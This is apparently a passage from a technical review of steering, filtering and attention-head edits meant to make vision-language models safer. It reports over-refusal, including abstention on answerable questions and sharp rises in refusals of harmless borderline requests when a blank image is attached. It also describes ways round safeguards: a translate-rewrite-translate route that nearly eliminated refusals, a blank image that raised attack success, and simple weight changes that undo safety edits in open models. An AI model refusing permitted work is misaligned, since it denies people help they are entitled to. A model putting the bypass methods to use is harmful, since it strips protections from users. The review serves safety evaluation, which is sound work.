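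A model may also have the information a user needs but not give it. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) tested three vision-language models on ordinary questions about images, with and without an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not explicitly visible. The paper calls this a safety instruction, although it concerns unsupported claims rather than toxic content. Qwen3-VL-8B answered every question without the instruction, but with it abstained on 32% of questions from VQA-v2, a general test, and 56% of those from POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in the picture.

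To find out whether the models still used the image when they abstained, the researchers corrupted it and measured the change in the score of the first output token. For layer $\ell$ this is

$$V_\ell = z_\ell^{\text{clean}} - z_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}$$

The score remained sensitive to the image, and they conclude that the models still had the visual evidence but did not express it. The measurement alone can't establish this. When a model abstains, its first token begins a phrase such as "Not visible", so the result shows that the decision to abstain depended on the image, but not whether the model knew the answer.

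Steering provides better evidence. The researchers subtracted a refusal direction, the difference between the average activations for abstentions and for answers. In Qwen3-VL-8B this had the following effects:

| Test | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2 | 63 → 81 | 32 → 9 | 5 → 10 |
| GQA | 53 → 63 | 28 → 5 | 19 → 32 |
| POPE | 41 → 68 | 56 → 1 | 3 → 33 |

On VQA-v2, most of the answers that replaced abstentions were correct, so the model had evidently been abstaining on questions it could answer. On POPE, about half were wrong, the rate expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions, so many of those abstentions may have been justified. Gupta and Chakraborty call the increase in errors modest, but that does not fit this model's POPE results.

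An edit that suppresses toxic words could also hide information. When SGM's edited model wrote about peace and equality instead of the toxic slogan in a picture, it may still have read the slogan correctly. Researchers could test this by asking the edited and unedited models to identify a hateful meme's message and target, then comparing their accuracy.

Over-suppression is easier to avoid if the edit depends on the input. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to answer questions on some school subjects and refuse those on others. Without a gate to leave permitted questions alone, steering made a model refuse 97% of them. With a learned gate, the model refused only 0.5% of them and still refused 95% of the questions it was meant to refuse. School subjects are easy to tell apart, whereas a request to write a racist caption and a request to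 explain one can involve the same picture and most of the same words.

### Irrelevant images, other languages and several harms

Even a blank image can change whether a model refuses. Zhang, Feng and colleagues sent models the same written requests with and without a plain white image (*The Uncontrolled Variable*, September 2026). The requests were neutral, harmless but risky-sounding (the borderline column in the table), or harmful. The table gives percentages without and with the image.

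| Model | Neutral requests refused | Borderline requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |

In the first three models, the blank picture prevented some harmful answers but made the models refuse far more harmless requests. Telling them to ignore the picture reduced this increase in refusals by only 6 to 12 points.

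Refusal rates depend on which uninformative image the user attaches. Changing the picture from white to black raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate by 22 points. In Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, the refusal rate was 16 points higher with a large white picture than with a small one. People may attach images more often to sensitive requests, but caution for that reason should not vary with the choice of uninformative image. A larger picture also adds more tokens to the input, but when the researchers padded the request with the same amount of irrelevant text instead, refusals did not rise above their original level.

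The effect of a blank picture can vary by model. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on borderline requests by 28 to 32 points in three separate runs, but in Pixtral-12B, another open model, it raised the attack success rate from 48% to 81%.

These results complicate any edit whose strength researchers set using one kind of image. The method of D'Incà and colleagues subtracts the average effect of randomly coloured pictures before it steers, which should help, but one average can't correct for every colour and size. Tests of head edits should therefore vary image size and colour and include requests without an image. Qwen3-VL-8B would be a good model for finding which heads respond to a blank picture.

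#### Languages and coded hate

The toxicity tests in the six cases used English. Head Pursuit ranks heads by how well rows of the unembedding matrix explain their output, and the row for an English insult differs from the row for its German equivalent. Inverting heads chosen with English words would also suppress German insults if the same heads contribute the underlying concept in both languages, but researchers would have to test this.

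The study of requests to rewrite hate speech tested English and five other languages. Refusal rates were lower in most of the other five than in English, and lowest in Chinese. Translating English hate speech into Chinese, rewriting it there and translating it back cut refusals from 11.8% to 1.1%. An edit calibrated on English refusals could therefore be too strong or too weak in another language.

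Coded hate causes a different problem because it uses ordinary words. If a hateful community adopts the name of a fruit as an insult, the model has the same unembedding row for both meanings. A word list will miss the insult if it omits the name, but adding the name may select heads that the model needs to describe the fruit.

#### Several kinds of harm

Steering that reduces one kind of harmful answer can increase another. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten steering methods on three text-only models, measuring the share of harmful requests that received a safe response. In Llama 3.1 8B, K-Steering raised this share from 71.5% to 85.0% for hate but lowered it from 86.5% to 70.0% for self-harm. CAST, which applies a refusal vector only when a request meets certain conditions, lowered the average over seven categories from 72.4% to 69.1%.

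Their own method, CAM-Steer, estimates the risk in each category separately. For category $k$ it stores the normalised average activation for safe examples, $s_k$, and for unsafe ones, $u_k$. It then compares both with the current activation $z$, rescaled to length one:

$$m_k = z\cdot u_k - z\cdot s_k$$

The method converts this margin into a weight between 0 and 1. If a request involves both fraud and a violation of privacy, both categories should get large weights, and the method combines their safety directions into a single direction $d$ at right angles to $z$. It then turns the original activation $h$ toward $d$ by an angle $\theta$ that depends on the weights:

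$$h' = \|h\|\,(\cos\theta\; z + \sin\theta\; d)$$

The edited activation keeps its original length, and if all the weights are zero, nothing changes.

CAM-Steer raised Llama's average to 92.7%, compared with 87.1% for a fixed steering vector. The fixed vector also made the model worse at answering safe questions that sound dangerous. On a test of these questions, the model scored 85% with the fixed vector and 96% with CAM-Steer.

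On 628 requests that combined two to five kinds of harm, CAM-Steer raised Qwen3-8B's share of safe responses from 83.3% to 88.9%, a gain of about 35 safe responses. The fixed vector lowered that share slightly. The unsteered model did best on requests with five kinds of harm, responding safely to 26 of 28, perhaps because such requests are more obviously harmful.

These experiments steer whole layers in text-only models and mostly measure compliance. They are still a good reason to report results for head edits by category, since an average could hide a decline in one category. None of these ordinary tests measures how well an edit holds up against someone searching for inputs that defeat it.

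### Training, filters and correction during decoding

Developers can reduce toxic output at several points between the training of a model and the moment a user reads its answer.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The model's weights, before use | Good example answers and computing power |
| Input filter | The request, before the model answers | A classifier, but no access to the model's internals |
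| Output filter | The finished answer | A classifier, but no access to the model's internals |
| Decoding-time correction | The choice of each next token | Internal activations and a trained probe |
| Adaptive layer steering | Whole layers, when the activations suggest a problem | Internal activations and contrasting examples |
| Head or neuron edit | Selected components, usually on every input | The weights and a way to choose the components |

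Filters are the only safeguards in the table that a company can add to a model it accesses only through someone else's interface. Toxicity classifiers' errors matter more in a filter than in evaluating an edit, because each false alarm can block a real person's request or answer. Rewriting the filter's policy may not prevent these errors. When Chance and Chang changed the policy for Google's ShieldGemma filter to allow reclaimed language, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed slurs but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so part of the change was greater leniency towards slurs in general.

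#### SafeSteer

*SafeSteer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) corrects a vision-language model's answer while the model writes it. At each step, the model proposes several likely tokens. A linear probe scores the activation that each token would produce, and the method samples the next token using these scores instead of the model's own. When the probe classifies a request as harmful, the method also adds a steering vector. This vector is meant to make harmful images look more like harmful text, which the models refuse more reliably. As printed in the paper, the vector points the opposite way, from text attacks to image attacks, so anyone reproducing the method should check the sign.

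The table shows percentages before and after. The first two columns are attack success rates, and the last is a score on a general test of visual skills.

| Model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | Harmless requests refused | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42.8 → 23.4 | 37.6 → 30.4 | 15.8 → 14.0 | 31.0 → 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2 → 1.8 | 15.1 → 1.8 | 21.3 → 15.4 | 57.5 → 52.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.6 → 0.6 | 2.7 → 0.7 | 22.2 → 11.3 | 46.6 → 56.0 |

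SafeSteer worked much better on the Qwen models than on LLaVA, where the self-review defence ECSO outperformed it on MM-SafetyBench (26.6%). SafeSteer slowed Qwen2.5-VL only slightly, from 98 to 93 tokens per second, while ECSO slowed it to 29.

Qwen3-VL's MM-Vet score surprisingly rose by almost ten points. The researchers used 200 harmless examples from MM-Vet to study the activations. If they also trained the probe on these examples, the MM-Vet scores do not measure how SafeSteer affects responses to unfamiliar harmless requests. The unprotected Qwen3-VL answered only 2.7% of the harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench. Because newer models comply with harmful requests less often, older benchmarks leave little room to show that an added safeguard helps.

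In principle, choosing among likely tokens could make a caption less toxic by replacing an obscenity with a milder word and leaving the rest of the sentence alone. But SafeSteer's probe was trained to detect harmful requests, not toxic wording, so captions would need a different probe.

#### Steering only when needed

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues add a gate to existing steering methods. For every token, a small classifier at each layer estimates how closely the activation $t$ resembles activations from toxic text. If $g$ is this estimate, between 0 and 1, and $T(t)$ is the fully steered activation, the model uses

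$$t' = (1-g)\,t + g\,T(t)$$

They trained the gates and steering on only 32 toxic and 64 non-toxic sentences. Like Basile and colleagues, they measured toxicity with a RoBERTa classifier on responses to TET prompts. For each method, they chose the strength that lowered toxicity most while staying within set limits on perplexity and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In Qwen 2.5 7B, toxicity fell from 29.4% to 14.2% with an ordinary steering vector and to 9.8% with the gated version. MMLU accuracy was about 73% with either, compared with 74% for the unedited model. In Gemma 2 2B, the gate made less difference, lowering toxicity from 4.5% to 3.5%.

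CAST cut Qwen's toxicity to 11.1% here, although it slightly lowered safety in the study of seven harm categories. The two studies used different models and measured different outcomes, and a method that is good at reducing toxic wording may not be good at preventing harmful compliance.

This kind of gate could also control sign inversion. If a head normally adds $a$ to the residual stream, the gated version would add

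$$(1-g)\,a + g\,(-a) = (1-2g)\,a$$

When the gate value $g$ is 0, the head works normally. At $g = 0.5$ it contributes nothing, and at $g = 1$ its output is fully reversed. A gate would avoid much of Head Pursuit's interference with harmless text if it could distinguish writing an insult from quoting one.

### Who can apply an edit, and who can remove it

Head edits require access to a model's weights, or at least to its activations while it runs. The company that hosts a closed model can edit it, but its customers normally can't. Anyone with suitable hardware can apply or remove an edit in an open-weight model.

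A user with access to the weights can often undo an edit easily. If a developer has made a sign inversion permanent by replacing a head's block of the output matrix, $W_O$, with $-W_O$, the user can change the sign back. The user can also subtract a steering vector that the developer folded into the bias terms, or divide by 0.4 to reverse damping by a factor of 0.4. Setting a block to zero destroys information, but this helps little if the original model is still available for download. If the developer has released only the edited version, restoring the behaviour would probably require training the model further.

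Users can also reverse the purpose of an edit. When Gupta and Chakraborty added their refusal direction to Qwen3-VL-8B's activations instead of subtracting it, abstentions on VQA-v2 rose from 32% to 45%. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues acknowledge that people could use steering for censorship or to bypass a model's safeguards. Further training can also undo a model's safety training, but reversing a known head edit takes no training examples and almost no computation.

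Head edits are therefore better suited to preventing accidental toxicity than to stopping people who want toxic output. A company that runs a captioning service could use one to make obscene descriptions less common, since its customers could not change the weights. Publishing an edited open-weight model would help users who don't undo the edit.

None of the papers behind the six cases reports a released product that uses a head edit. Most of their experiments on vision-language models used models that are now old. The newest models Basile and colleagues edited were Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, but they did not measure toxicity in either. Other researchers have intervened in more recent open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5 9B, but they steered whole layers toward or away from refusal, or redirected heads that attend to images.
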